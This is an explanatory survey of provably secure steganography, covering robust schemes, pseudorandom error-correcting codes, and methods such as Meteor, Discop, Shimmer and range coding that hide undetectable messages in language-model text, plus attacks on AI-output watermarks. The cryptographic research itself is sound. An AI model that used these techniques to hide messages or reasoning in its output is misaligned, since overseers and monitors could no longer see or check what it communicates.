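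| Chosen-covertext, by Berndt and Liśkiewicz | The exact challenge | Trapdoor permutations, collision-resistant hashing | Any memoryless channel with enough min-entropy |

### Limiting what the warden may change

If a scheme rejects every altered stegotext, the warden can destroy a hidden message by changing one document. Hopper points out that chosen-covertext security and robustness contradict each other, because a robust scheme must still decode an altered stegotext, which is what a replay attack needs.

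No scheme can be robust against a warden who can alter messages without limit. He could replace all of Alice's documents with fresh samples from the channel, and Bob would receive the same distribution whatever message she had hidden. Hopper and colleagues therefore limit the warden with a relation R, a list of permitted substitutions. If Alice sends x, the warden may deliver y only if the pair (x, y) is in R. He can't drop documents or change their order. Alice and Bob know R but not which permitted substitutions he will make.

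In the robustness game, the warden may first have Alice encode hiddentexts of his choice. He then picks a final hiddentext and history, receives the stegotext, and makes permitted substitutions. He wins if Bob decodes anything other than that final hiddentext. The scheme is robust if it is undetectable in the usual chosen-hiddentext game and every efficient warden has only a negligible probability of winning the robustness game.

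Some relations still give the warden too much power. If he may replace either of Alice's two postcards with a beach, he can deliver nothing but beaches, and Bob learns nothing. The general measure of this power is the largest probability that a single substitute can cover:

d = max over histories H and substitutes y of Σ Pr[x | H], summed over all x with (x, y) in R

If d is 1, there is a history after which the warden can replace anything Alice might send with the same document. Robust communication therefore requires d to be less than 1, a condition that Hopper and colleagues call admissibility.

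Suppose a program generates pictures of beaches, mountains, forests and cities, all four equally often and with many variations of each. The warden may replace a picture only with another of the same scene. Any given beach picture can then replace only beach pictures, which make up a quarter of the output, so d = 1/4.

### A robust scheme for one bit

Admissibility is also sufficient if Alice and Bob share a sampling program, a PRF key and a counter. In the scheme of Hopper and colleagues, Alice and Bob run the program with the PRF's output as its random bits to generate two sequences of l documents, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1. Alice sends the sequence for the bit she wants to hide. Bob checks which of the two sequences the warden could have turned into the documents he received.

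Alice never discards a document, and each one is a sample from the program with pseudorandom bits as its input. A warden who detects her has therefore broken the PRF. The correct sequence always passes Bob's check. The warden never sees the other sequence, so each of its documents fits what Bob received with probability at most d. Hence

Pr[Bob can't tell which bit Alice sent] ≤ d^l + insecurity of the PRF

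With d = 1/4 and ten pictures, the first term is 4^−10, or less than one in a million. Using ten pictures to carry one hidden bit gives a rate of only 0.1 hidden bits per picture.

### The most a robust scheme can carry

Hopper and colleagues proved that no scheme designed to work for every channel and relation with a given d can reliably send more than

log₂(1/d) bits per document

For the pictures, the limit is log₂(4) = 2 bits per picture. If the warden replaces each picture with a random one of the same scene, Bob learns only the sequence of scenes, and there are four possible scenes for each picture. If Alice tried to send three bits per picture, ten pictures would need to represent 2³⁰ hiddentexts, but there are only 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ sequences of scenes. Bob would decode a random hiddentext correctly at most once in 1,024 attempts. The general proof uses the same kind of warden on a channel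 of random bit strings, where he may flip a limited number of bits. His random substitutions act as a noisy channel with a capacity of log₂(1/d), and any code with a rate above that capacity fails almost every time if the message is long enough.

A second scheme from the same paper comes close to the limit. For example, with a 128-bit security parameter and d = 1/4, Alice can divide the hiddentext into seven-bit blocks and send four pictures for each block. The PRF derives these pictures from the block and all the blocks before it. Bob tries all 128 possible values of each block. A wrong value fits all four pictures with probability 4^−4 = 1/256, so on average he finds about one false match for every two blocks.

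Bob keeps every match as a candidate and goes on to the next block. Each false candidate produces only half a match on average in that block, so the false candidates soon disappear. At the end, Alice sends 64 more pictures derived from the whole hiddentext. A wrong candidate fits all of them with probability 4^−64 = 2^−128.

Sending a 700-bit hiddentext this way takes 400 pictures plus the final 64, or 1.5 bits per picture. The rate approaches 1.75 for longer hiddentexts. Sending the bits separately with ten pictures each would take 7,000 pictures and could still fail 0.07 per cent of the time.

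### Codes that look random

Unlike these robust schemes, the random-looking codes that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* need no shared sampling program or synchronised counter.

Bob's secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check names t positions in the codeword, and the number of ones at those positions must be even. Alice uses a public key to produce a random string that passes all the checks, and then flips some of its bits at random. If each bit has been flipped with probability p by the time it reaches Bob, then

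Pr[a check still holds] = ½ + ½·(1 − 2p)^t

With p = 0.1 and t = 10, this probability is 0.554. Out of 10,000 checks, about 5,540 hold for a damaged codeword and about 5,000 for a random string. The count for a random string almost never exceeds 5,300, so Bob can recognise the damaged codeword.

Without the flips that Alice adds, simple algebra would expose the structure. The proof relies on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption that noisy codewords of a random linear code look random even to someone who has the code's public description. Christ and Gunn assume either that LPN resists attackers with running times up to about 2^√n for n-bit codewords, or that efficient attackers can neither break LPN nor tell whether the public key conceals a sparse check.

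Bob learns only whether a codeword is present. Alice can send bits by using a codeword for 1 and a random string for 0, but this is very inefficient. More efficiently, she can send only a short random seed this way, then encode the hiddentext with an ordinary error-correcting code and mask the result with bits that a PRG derives from the seed. The length of the whole message is then proportional to the length of the hiddentext.

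When Alice hides such a codeword in her documents, the warden may replace a limited fraction of them with any documents he likes. Since f is public, he can choose each substitute so that it has the wrong bit. The code can be designed to tolerate any fixed fraction of wrong bits below one half, as long as the warden chooses them without knowing the secret key. This gave the first robust, provably undetectable stegosystem that requires no synchronised state.

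### How strong are these codes?

Robustness of this kind appears to need more than one-way functions. Alice and Bob can build a simple code from a PRF by starting with 128 random bits and computing each further bit from the 128 before it. Bob checks how many bits fit this pattern. If 1 per cent of the bits are wrong, 27 per cent of the checks involve no damaged bit, which is enough to recognise the codeword. If 10 per cent are wrong, only about one check in 800,000 is unaffected. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) shows that general cryptographic tools, even public-key encryption and random oracles, are not enough to handle a fixed fraction of errors if the construction uses them only as black boxes. On a channel of random bits, a robust stegosystem without shared state is itself a pseudorandom code, so the same obstacle applies.

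Sparse checks also make the codes easier to attack. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) note that all earlier codes with a fixed error rate hide patterns involving only about log n positions. An attacker can search every such pattern in about n^(log n) steps, a quasipolynomial number that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Using more positions would defeat the search but weaken Bob's signal. With t = 40 and 10 per cent errors, a check holds only 0.007 percentage points more often than it would for a random string, and Bob would need over a billion checks.

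Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, tested the parity-check code in watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify the output of an AI model. They could detect some versions in only about four million operations. Better parameters and key generation prevent the detection attacks, but a third attack removes the watermark. Reaching 128-bit security against that attack would require codewords of more than 16 million bits, about 500 times the length of the longest model output that Wang and colleagues considered.

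Christ and colleagues propose a code without sparse checks. They take codewords of a Reed–Solomon code, secretly shuffle the positions, secretly relabel the symbols at each position, and add noise. They conjecture that the results look random even to attackers with nearly exponential running times. The general conjecture fails if the shuffling, the relabeling, or the noise is left out. The evidence for the conjecture is still limited. On the order of log n codewords are almost perfectly random even to an observer with unlimited computing power, and the conjecture follows from one that cryptographers had already used for another purpose.

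This code tolerates a fixed fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the attacker has the secret key. Insertions and deletions are especially hard to handle because each one shifts everything after it. But Alice and Bob must share a key, because nobody knows how to make a public-key version.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does give public-key codes that survive such edits. A random procedure repeats bits of a string so that k edits usually become on the order of k² substitutions, which a parity-check code can handle. The binary codes carry almost half a hidden bit per transmitted bit. But the number of edits they tolerate must grow more slowly than the length n, for example as n^0.9, so the tolerable fraction shrinks as messages get longer.

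### Robust messages in generated text

When a message is hidden in text from a language model, the warden's natural attack is to edit or reword the text. Several recent schemes have provably undetectable output and a stated limit on how much editing the hidden message can survive.

*STEAD* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Alice hides bits only at positions where small changes to the text won't prevent Bob from recovering them. Bob is guaranteed to recover the message if the number of edits is less than half the number of these robust positions at every step. The number of insertions and deletions must also be less than the number of tokens Bob searches to either side for text that has moved. For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has at least 200 robust positions at every step and Bob searches five tokens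 either way, the message survives fewer than 100 edits, of which fewer than five may be insertions or deletions.

A scheme in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) needs no pseudorandom code. Alice generates the first block of text normally and hashes it with a key. She uses the result to mask an ordinary error-correcting codeword, which she hides in the remaining blocks. Bob can recover the message even if a fixed fraction of those blocks change, but loses the whole message if the warden alters the first block. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle.

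*Alkaid* (2026) instead keeps the possible stegotexts far enough apart that Bob can choose the one closest to the edited text he receives. Its undetectability depends on a secure pseudorandom generator. The experiments measure robustness by how often decoding succeeds.

Assuming a limited number of edits is more realistic for a warden who changes a few words than for one who paraphrases every sentence. Perry and colleagues designed their schemes for paraphrasing, so they derive the hidden bits from a text's meaning instead of its exact words. They define a weak and a strong form of robustness for two kinds of attacker. But no scheme can withstand a warden who can replace the text with an unrelated one of equal quality. Christ and colleagues cite a formal version of this result for watermarks, in which the attacker only needs to be able to turn any response into a random one that is just as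 good.

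## What changes when the sender knows the channel's probabilities?

Language models let Alice compute suitable text directly instead of searching for it by rejection sampling. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2. A random number then selects the next token. *Shimmer* (Bai, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats these steps as two separate algorithms, a deterministic predictor and a randomised sampler. Alice replaces only the random number.

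If the channel is the model's own output, Alice has a perfect sampling oracle, because she can draw from the channel's exact distribution at the same point in the text as often as she likes. She also learns the probabilities, which the oracle of 2002 did not provide. Ding, Chen and colleagues point out in *Discop* (2023) that some image generators produce samples without probabilities. Rejection sampling suits these generators, while models that predict one token or pixel at a time allow faster methods.

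The exponential lower bound on draws no longer applies, because it covers only black-box schemes. Alice needs one evaluation of the model per token, however many bits the token carries. The number of bits can also vary from token to token, so the channel's Shannon entropy, rather than its min-entropy, limits the average.

### Choosing a point in an interval

Suppose a weather report begins "Tomorrow will be", and the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.4, "cloudy" 0.3, "wet" 0.2 and "foggy" 0.1. Alice and Bob divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the four words, giving each a length equal to its probability. They share the key of a PRG, and proceed as follows:

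1. Alice takes the next 64 bits of the hiddentext and flips each bit for which the PRG's output is 1.
2. She reads the result as a binary fraction, which is a point between 0 and 1.
3. She sends the word whose interval contains that point.
4. Bob finds the leading binary digits that all points in the word's interval share. He undoes the flips in those digits and obtains the same number of hiddentext bits.

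Alice and Bob then move on to the next word, using new PRG output and the hiddentext bits that Bob hasn't yet learned. For example, if the hiddentext begins 0110 and the PRG's output begins 1001, the flipped bits begin 1111. Read as a binary fraction, they give a point of at least 0.9375, so Alice sends "foggy", which covers the points from 0.9 to 1. All of those points begin with 111 in binary, and Bob uses the PRG's first three bits, 100, to flip 111 back to 011.

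| Word | Interval | In binary | Bits Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0 to 0.4 | 0.0000… to 0.0110… | 1 |
| cloudy | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.0110… to 0.1011… | 0 |
| wet | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1011… to 0.1110… | 1 |
| foggy | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1110… to 0.1111… | 3 |

On average, Bob learns

0.4·1 + 0.3·0 + 0.2·1 + 0.1·3 = 0.9 bits

The entropy of the distribution is

0.4·log₂(1/0.4) + 0.3·log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2·log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1·log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

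so this method uses about 49 per cent of it. Much of the loss comes from "cloudy", whose interval contains the midpoint and therefore reveals nothing. Arranging the words in the order sunny, foggy, wet, cloudy raises the average to 1.4 bits. No order does better, because the points of an interval of length p can share at most log₂(1/p) leading digits, rounded down.

### Why the text gives nothing away

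If the flips were truly random, Alice's point would be equally likely to fall anywhere, regardless of the hiddentext. Each word would then appear with its probability in the channel, apart from a tiny rounding error because a 64-bit point can take only 2⁶⁴ values.

The reduction for rejection sampling therefore works here too, with a PRG in place of the PRF. The program that attacks the PRG uses the string it has to identify for the flips. For l tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens,

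insecurity of the scheme (time t) ≤ insecurity of the PRG (time t + T) + l·V/2⁶⁵

where T is the time that the encoding takes. For a thousand tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last term is about 3·10⁻¹². With 32-bit points it would be about 0.01, so the extra precision is worth having.

Alice must not use the same random bits twice. Suppose she sent "wet" and then used the leftover bits for the next word without flipping them again. Her point lay between 0.7 and 0.9, so removing its leading 1 leaves a point between 0.4 and 0.8. If the next word had the same four probabilities, it could only be "cloudy" or "wet", whereas half of normal continuations would be "sunny" or "foggy".

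The same rule applies across messages. In the pseudocode for *Shimmer* and *Discop*, the PRG restarts from the same key for every message. A warden who requested the same hiddentext twice after the same prompt would therefore receive the same text twice. Alice and Bob can prevent this with a shared counter or a new key for each message.

### From Meteor to range coding

The method in the weather example is essentially Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021. It replaced an older approach based on arithmetic coding, a compression technique that represents a text as an interval that narrows as the text gets longer. Compression turns predictable text into random-looking bits, so decompressing random-looking bits should produce natural text. Tri Van Le proposed a stegosystem based on this principle in 2003, and researchers later applied it to neural networks.

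Arithmetic coding uses almost all the entropy, but rounding distorts the probabilities. Ding and colleagues add that a longer hiddentext reduces this distortion, but a longer key does not.

Meteor draws new flips for each token to avoid reusing randomness, but it discards any information the current token leaves incomplete. Its published code also departs from the proof. According to Ding and colleagues, the code cuts off, rescales and rounds the model's probabilities before using them. This probably explains why Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, measured a clear difference between Meteor's token probabilities and those of the language model GPT-2.

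*Discop* hides bits in the choice between several points. Alice and Bob both know a pseudorandom point r between 0 and 1. Alice uses r to send a 0. To send a 1, she uses the point half a unit further along, starting again from 0 if she passes 1. No word in the weather example has a probability above ½, so the two points always give different words and Bob always learns one bit. To send two bits, Alice chooses among four points a quarter of a unit apart. These give four different words only 20 per cent of the time, and Bob can tell when they do because he knows r. The rest of the time Alice sends one bit, so the average is 1.2 bits per word.

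Ding and colleagues improve on this by arranging the words in a tree. In the example, the tree first separates "sunny" from the rest, then "cloudy" from the other two, and finally "wet" from "foggy". Each split can carry one bit:

- The first split carries a bit 80 per cent of the time, because its two sides have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.
- Alice reaches the second split 60 per cent of the time, and it always carries a bit because its sides are equal.
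- She reaches the third 30 per cent of the time, and it carries a bit in two thirds of those cases.

The average is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6 bits, or 87 per cent of the entropy. But the program has to build a new tree over the whole vocabulary for every token.

*Excuse me, sir? Your language model is leaking (information)* (Or Zamir, 2024) describes another method of hiding an arbitrary payload in a language model's response. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell the response from an ordinary one.

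Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 carry unused information over to the next token. *Shimmer* treats the hiddentext as a binary fraction and adds a pseudorandom number to it, wrapping around to 0 if the sum reaches 1. Suppose the hiddentext is 010101…, or one third, and the pseudorandom number is 0.4. The sum is 0.733, which falls in the interval for "wet", 0.7 to 0.9, so Alice sends that word. Bob subtracts 0.4 from both ends of the interval and learns that the hiddentext lies between 0.3 and 0.5. All fractions in that range begin with 01, so he has two bits. "Wet" carries 2.32 bits of information, and the remaining 0.32 bits narrow the range for the next word.

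Meteor cannot do this because undoing its flips scatters an interval into separate pieces. Subtraction usually leaves an interval whole, but sometimes it puts part of the interval near 0 and the rest near 1. The basic version of *Shimmer* then ignores that token. Bai and colleagues prove that a token still provides, on average, at least two thirds of the entropy minus 0.2 bits.

Yan and Murawaki treat the hiddentext as one whole number. An 8-bit hiddentext is a number from 0 to 255. Suppose it is 100 and the first pseudorandom shift is 128. The result is 228, which is 89 per cent of the way along the range, so Alice sends "wet" and keeps the part of the range that belongs to that word, from 179.2 to 230.4. She then shifts the number by a new pseudorandom amount within this smaller range and chooses the next word. She continues until the range is small enough to identify a single whole number.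 Bob follows the words forwards to find all the ranges, then undoes the shifts from last to first.

Yan and Murawaki show by experiment, but do not prove, that this method uses practically all the entropy. Bob cannot recover any part of the hiddentext until he has the whole text.

Yan and Murawaki's security proof has a weak point at the end of the message. With a 128-bit hiddentext, Alice stops at about the point where the probabilities of her tokens multiply to 2^−128. This product would vary much more among normal texts of the same length. A warden who knows the model and the prompt can check for this by multiplying the probabilities, even if, as Yan and Murawaki argue, he can't efficiently compute the chance of stopping at a given token. Alice could remove this clue by continuing until the range has length 1 or less, a point Bob can also compute, and then letting the model finish the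 text normally.

### How much of the entropy the schemes use

Yan and Murawaki compared the schemes by hiding 128 random bits in each of 1,000 texts. Each text continued ten words from a web page, and the models sampled from their whole vocabulary. SparSamp, a scheme from 2025, sends the hiddentext in blocks of fixed length and moves to the next block once the tokens so far fit only one possible block.

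| Scheme | Entropy used, GPT-2 | Bits per second, GPT-2 | Entropy used, Llama 2 7B | Bits per second, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 72% | 950 | 69% | 99 |
| Meteor, reordered | 82% | 25 | 82% | 50 |
| Discop without the tree | 39% | 218 | 43% | 128 |
| Discop with the tree | 95% | 44 | 96% | 26 |
| SparSamp | 97% | 1,268 | 98% | 326 |
| Range coding with shifts | 100% | 1,555 | 101% | 146 |

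The figure of 101 per cent arose because the generated texts happened to contain slightly more information than average. The newer schemes no longer trade speed for capacity. SparSamp is more than twice as fast as range coding on the larger model and uses almost as much of the entropy.

Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, use the candidate list of adaptive dynamic sampling, in which Alice and Bob draw a token for each possible beginning of the hiddentext. Because Alice and Bob now know the probabilities, the list can hold up to 2²⁰ candidates, which means about a million draws per token. To speed up the draws, they make one pass over the vocabulary to prepare a table, after which each draw takes a single comparison.

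When Llama 3 answered chat prompts, the hiddentext made up 99 per cent of the text's total information, compared with 93 per cent for SparSamp in the same test. The table uses a slightly different measure, which divides by the average entropy. Pang and Bai also prove that the capacity approaches the entropy as the list and the hiddentext get longer.

Alice appends 20 pseudorandom bits that Bob can check to identify the true candidate at the end. Pang and Bai put the chance of a decoding error below one in a million, but that is the chance for each wrong candidate. The list holds between half a million and a million candidates, so the expected number of false matches is up to one per message. There were no errors in the 1,000 texts tested. Forty check bits would reduce the risk to about one in a million even with a full list.

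High utilisation doesn't help much if the text has little entropy. GPT-2 had nearly six bits of entropy per token in Yan and Murawaki's test, so range coding could hide 128 bits in about 22 tokens. Llama 3's answers to chat prompts had only about 0.67 bits per token, so the same hiddentext would need about 190 tokens. Bai and colleagues consider it almost impossible to apply rejection sampling directly to such predictable models.

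### What the receiver has to share

In rejection sampling, Bob can decode with a key and perhaps a counter. Here he has to reconstruct the intervals, so he needs the same probabilities as Alice at every token. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists what Alice and Bob must agree on: the model, its tokeniser, the pseudorandom generator, the keys and the initial text. They also need the same sampling settings, such as how many of the most likely tokens the model may choose from.

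The model is easy to share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) notes that provably secure methods generally require no training, so both parties can download the same public model. The prompt is harder to share, because if Alice steered the model with a prompt and published only its answer, Bob would have to know the prompt from another source.

The two computers must also produce the same numbers. If Bob's computer put the boundary between "sunny" and "cloudy" at 0.40001 instead of 0.4, Bob would occasionally decode a word into the wrong bits. In schemes that carry information over from one token to the next, the error would also affect later tokens. Yan and Murawaki used Python's high-precision decimal arithmetic because ordinary precision could cause decoding errors.

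### Why the same text can decode differently

Bob receives text, not the tokens that Alice chose, and the same text can sometimes come from different tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, Alice's model might produce "anything" as "any" followed by "thing", while Bob's tokeniser reads it as a single token. Bob then uses the wrong interval. The model's later predictions depend on how the earlier text was divided, so the rest of the message may be wrong too. An ordinary error-correcting code cannot reliably repair these errors.

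In tests of *Discop*, Qi and colleagues found errors in 1.8 to 2.8 per cent of the hidden bits with Llama 2 in English. With Baichuan2 in Chinese, the rate was 1.7 to 6.3 per cent. Earlier remedies removed ambiguous tokens from the model's choices. Decoding then worked perfectly, but the text stopped following the model's distribution, so the security proof no longer applied.

The SyncPool method keeps every token. It groups tokens when one is the beginning of another, as with "any" and "anything". The hiddentext selects only the group, and a shared pseudorandom number selects the token within it. Bob can identify the group from the text, then use the same number to find the exact token. Since both choices follow the model's probabilities, the text remains undetectable.

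The choice within a group carries no hidden bits, so grouping can leave much of the entropy unused. When Llama 2 could choose from the 16 most likely tokens, grouping reduced the share of entropy that *Discop* used from 84 to 66 per cent. With 256 tokens, ambiguous groups were much more common, and the share fell from 88 to 18 per cent. In Chinese with 256 tokens, it fell only from 94 to 73 per cent. The near-perfect utilisation figures in comparisons of schemes therefore overstate how much Alice can send as plain text if she needs error-free decoding.

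### Returning to samples alone

Many companies let users request text from a model but don't reveal its probabilities. Pang and Bai designed adaptive dynamic sampling for this situation. It needs only a sampler that accepts a seed.

The crucial difference from the 2002 oracle is that the seed lets Bob reproduce Alice's samples. Alice also never rejects a token for having the wrong label. The hiddentext determines which draw she sends before she makes any, so the token she sends is an ordinary sample. The only difference from normal output is that the seeds come from a PRG, so a warden who detects the scheme has broken the PRG.

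Both sides must make a large number of draws. Applying Meteor directly to such a sampler would take at least 2³² draws per token. Pang and Bai's main experiments made at most 512 draws per token and used between 91 and 94 per cent of the entropy. With Llama 3 and chat prompts, they embedded 0.66 bits per token. At that rate, a 128-bit hiddentext would need about 195 tokens and between 50,000 and 100,000 draws, which Bob would have to repeat.

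In the experiments, this took no longer than normal generation, about 0.03 seconds per token. But Pang and Bai ran the models on their own hardware, where all the draws for a token can come from one evaluation of the model. If every draw were a separate request to a company's server, the scheme would be far slower and more expensive.

It would also be less reliable. Several companies accept seeds but promise only to try to return the same output for the same seed. If Bob's draw for the true candidate differed from Alice's even once, he would cross out the correct hiddentext. Pang and Bai therefore recommend that users run the model themselves. But users who do so can usually see the probabilities too, and could use one of the faster schemes.

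### The gap between model text and human text

The proofs for all these schemes compare stegotext with the model's normal output. They do not show that stegotext resembles human writing. Yan and Murawaki separate the two questions with an inequality. If the gap between two kinds of text is the largest advantage that any warden, however powerful, could have in telling them apart, then

gap(human, stegotext) ≤ gap(human, model) + gap(model, stegotext)

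The last term is zero for an exact scheme with truly random numbers, and efficient wardens cannot detect the difference if a good PRG replaces them. The other term depends only on how well the model imitates human text, so cryptography cannot reduce it. An efficient detector that can tell the model's text from human text with an advantage of 0.3 can tell stegotext from human text with almost exactly the same advantage.

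The published detection tests have the same limitation. Yan and Murawaki trained neural networks to distinguish stegotext from the model's normal output, and the networks were right about half the time. Three human judges did no better. Both kinds of text came from the same model, so these results support the claim that the scheme preserves the model's distribution, but they don't show whether stegotext can be distinguished from human writing.

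Ding and colleagues reply that generated text and images are now so common that sharing them is normal. This makes the model's output a reasonable channel for someone who would plausibly publish it, such as the operator of an automated weather service. The argument doesn't help a prisoner whose letters the warden expects to be handwritten and personal. Pang and Bai also warn that their proof covers only the content of messages, so a warden can still draw conclusions from who writes to whom, how often and at what length.

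## How does this differ from information-theoretic security?

In 1998, four years before the chosen-hiddentext game appeared, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of undetectable steganography that puts no limit on the warden's computing power. It compares two probability distributions directly, without mentioning any program that tries to tell them apart. Let C(x) be the probability that covertext takes the value x, and S(x) the same for stegotext. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy

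D = Σ C(x)·log₂(C(x)/S(x)), summed over all x

D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, point out that Cachin's model assumes a warden who only watches. It also assumes that Alice, Bob and the warden all know the exact covertext distribution, whereas a black-box sender can only draw samples.

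### What relative entropy tells the warden

The warden has to turn the documents into a verdict, and no way of processing them can increase the relative entropy. The relative entropy between his verdicts on covertext and his verdicts on stegotext is therefore at most D. Suppose he never accuses an innocent sender and misses stegotext with probability β. He then answers "covertext" every time on covertext and with probability β on stegotext, so the relative entropy between the verdicts is log₂(1/β). This cannot exceed D, and therefore

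β ≥ 2^−D

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the time a faulty program sends a document that never occurs in the channel, and otherwise it sends an ordinary sample. Then D is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, and a warden who makes no false accusations must miss at least 99 per cent of stegotexts. A warden who reacts only to the impossible document misses exactly 99 per cent, so no better bound holds in general. Relative entropy adds up over independent documents, so for a batch of 100 documents from this program, D is 1.45 bits and the warden may miss as few as 37 per cent of such batches.

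If the warden accepts some false alarms, Pinsker's inequality limits his advantage to √(D·ln 2/2). For a single document from the faulty program, this limit is 0.07, while his best possible advantage is 0.01.

A small D thus guarantees a small advantage, but the converse is false. Suppose Alice never sends a document that makes up 2^−40 of normal traffic, but sends all others in their usual proportions. D is then infinite because its formula divides by zero, yet no warden's advantage can exceed 2^−40. For the schemes below, the measure of security is therefore the advantage of a warden with unlimited time.

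### Perfect, statistical and computational security

Cryptographers distinguish three grades of security by the wardens they consider and the advantage they tolerate.

| Security | Wardens considered | Largest advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All | 0 | STF with a truly random function |
| Statistical | All | Small, such as 2^−40 | STL with a truly random function, on a varied channel |
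| Computational | Efficient ones | Negligible in the key length | STF or STL with a PRF |

OneBit, OneBlock and STF are perfectly secure with a truly random function, so their security depends on a computational assumption only because they use a PRF instead. Alice and Bob use a PRF because the key for a truly random function would have to include a separate label for every possible document at every position. On the postcard channel, which has only two pictures, OneBit would need two key bits per card. With an alphabet of a million documents, it would need a million key bits for each document sent, and for photographs the table would be impossibly large.

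No cleverer scheme can combine a short key with security against every warden. Suppose the key has k bits and the warden picks a random hiddentext of n bits. He decodes the reply with each of the 2^k possible keys and answers "stegotext" if any of them yields his hiddentext. If the reply is stegotext, the true key does so, apart from decoding errors. If it is covertext, it has no connection with the hiddentext, and the 2^k keys produce at most 2^k of the 2^n possible hiddentexts. The warden's advantage is therefore at least

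1 − 2^(k−n) − unreliability

With a 128-bit key and 138 hidden bits, this exceeds 0.999 if decoding errors are rare enough. The total number of bits Alice ever hides under the same key is n. The attack needs up to 2¹²⁸ decodings, so it doesn't threaten computational security.

### A one-time pad for steganography

The one-time pad encrypts a message by flipping each bit whose corresponding bit in a fresh, secret random key is 1. It is perfectly secret, but the key has to be as long as the message. In *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*, Aggelos Kiayias and colleagues construct a steganographic counterpart, which they call a one-time stegosystem.

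OneBit looks up very few labels. To send l documents, Alice draws at most 2l candidates, so the labels of all other documents don't matter. Kiayias and colleagues therefore replace the random function with one from a smaller family, in which any 2l labels are within ε of independent coin tosses. The key specifies which function to use. Alice protects her hiddentext with an error-correcting code, then hides each bit of the result in one document. Even a warden with unlimited time can tell the labels from coin tosses with an advantage of at most ε, so his advantage in detecting the scheme is also at most ε.

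For long messages the key has about

2·(l + log₂(1/ε)) bits

plus a tiny term that depends on the size of the alphabet. Even with an ideal code and a very varied channel, OneBit needs about 5.3 documents per hidden bit, so a 128-bit hiddentext takes at least 678 documents. With ε = 2^−40, the key has about 1,440 bits, more than 11 times as many as the hiddentext.

*Randomness Efficient Steganography* (2009) reduces the key to little more than the length of the hiddentext. Alice first encrypts the hiddentext with a one-time pad. She divides the result into short blocks and hides each by rejection sampling, using a randomness extractor to label groups of documents. The key consists of the n-bit pad and a seed for the extractor. For long messages, the seed is short compared with the pad, and the insecurity is about 2^(−n/polylog n), where polylog n is some power of log n.

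The proof is difficult because Alice uses the same seed for every block. A fresh seed for each block would let the blocks be analysed separately, but would require too many key bits. With a single seed, the choice of one group of documents affects what the warden can infer about the others. The extractor must be much more accurate to compensate, which requires far more min-entropy from the channel. For a hiddentext of 1,024 bits in blocks of 11, with insecurity below 2^−40, each group needs about 300 bits of min-entropy.

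The seed can also be public. The secret key then has exactly n bits and the insecurity can be as low as 2^−n, provided that nobody can change the channel after seeing the seed. The public labelling in von Ahn and Hopper's scheme is likewise vulnerable to someone who can change the channel after seeing it.

Both one-time schemes become practical for long conversations with a PRG. Alice and Bob share a short seed, such as 128 bits, stretch it, and use each part of the output as the key for one message. They also have to remember how much of the output they have used. The insecurity is then at most

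insecurity of the PRG + (number of messages)·ε

The first term makes the security computational, because a warden with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, as in the attack on short keys. The second term comes from the one-time scheme and is present even with truly random keys. The theorem in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* omits this second term.

Kiayias and colleagues compare this construction with the original scheme when both use the same PRG. A standard method for building a PRF from a PRG generates on the order of k·log₂(l·S) pseudorandom bits for each document, where S is the size of the alphabet. For 678 documents, a 128-bit key and an alphabet of 2²⁰ documents, that is roughly 2.6 million bits, up to a constant factor. The one-time scheme needs about 1,600 bits for an ε of 2^−128. The saving is smaller in practice because programs normally use fast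 ciphers as PRFs instead of building them this way.

### Why a public key is not enough

Von Ahn and Hopper state that public-key steganography is impossible against a warden with unlimited computing power. The argument needs four premises:

1. The warden knows Bob's public key and the program that generated it.
2. Bob decodes with his secret key, the documents and the history, and has no other secret.
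3. Decoding almost always works. For every hiddentext, the probability of an error is at most some negligible μ, averaged over Bob's possible keys.
4. The warden can compute for as long as he likes.

By the first and fourth premises, the warden can run the key generator with every possible string of random bits. He keeps the runs that produce Bob's public key and picks one at random. This gives him a secret key that matches Bob's public key, though it may not be the secret key Bob holds.

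The warden's secret key works as well as Bob's. Alice never sees Bob's secret key, so her documents depend only on the public key. Given that public key, the warden's secret key has the same distribution as Bob's. By the second and third premises, it therefore decodes Alice's documents correctly with probability at least 1 − μ.

The warden can now test Alice. He submits a random hiddentext of n bits, decodes the reply, and answers "stegotext" if the hiddentext comes out. On covertext this happens with probability 2^−n, because the reply is unrelated to the hiddentext. His advantage is at least

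1 − μ − 2^−n

Even a single hidden bit gives the warden an advantage of almost ½. The argument fails for shared-key schemes because Alice's documents depend on the secret key, and the warden has no public key with which to recognise a suitable candidate.

Steganographic key exchange fails for the same reason. The warden can search for private random bits that fit Alice's documents, combine them with Bob's documents, and compute the key that Alice and Bob share. No encryption scheme can prevent this, so two people who start without a shared secret must rely on a computational assumption.

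### Perfect security for a known distribution

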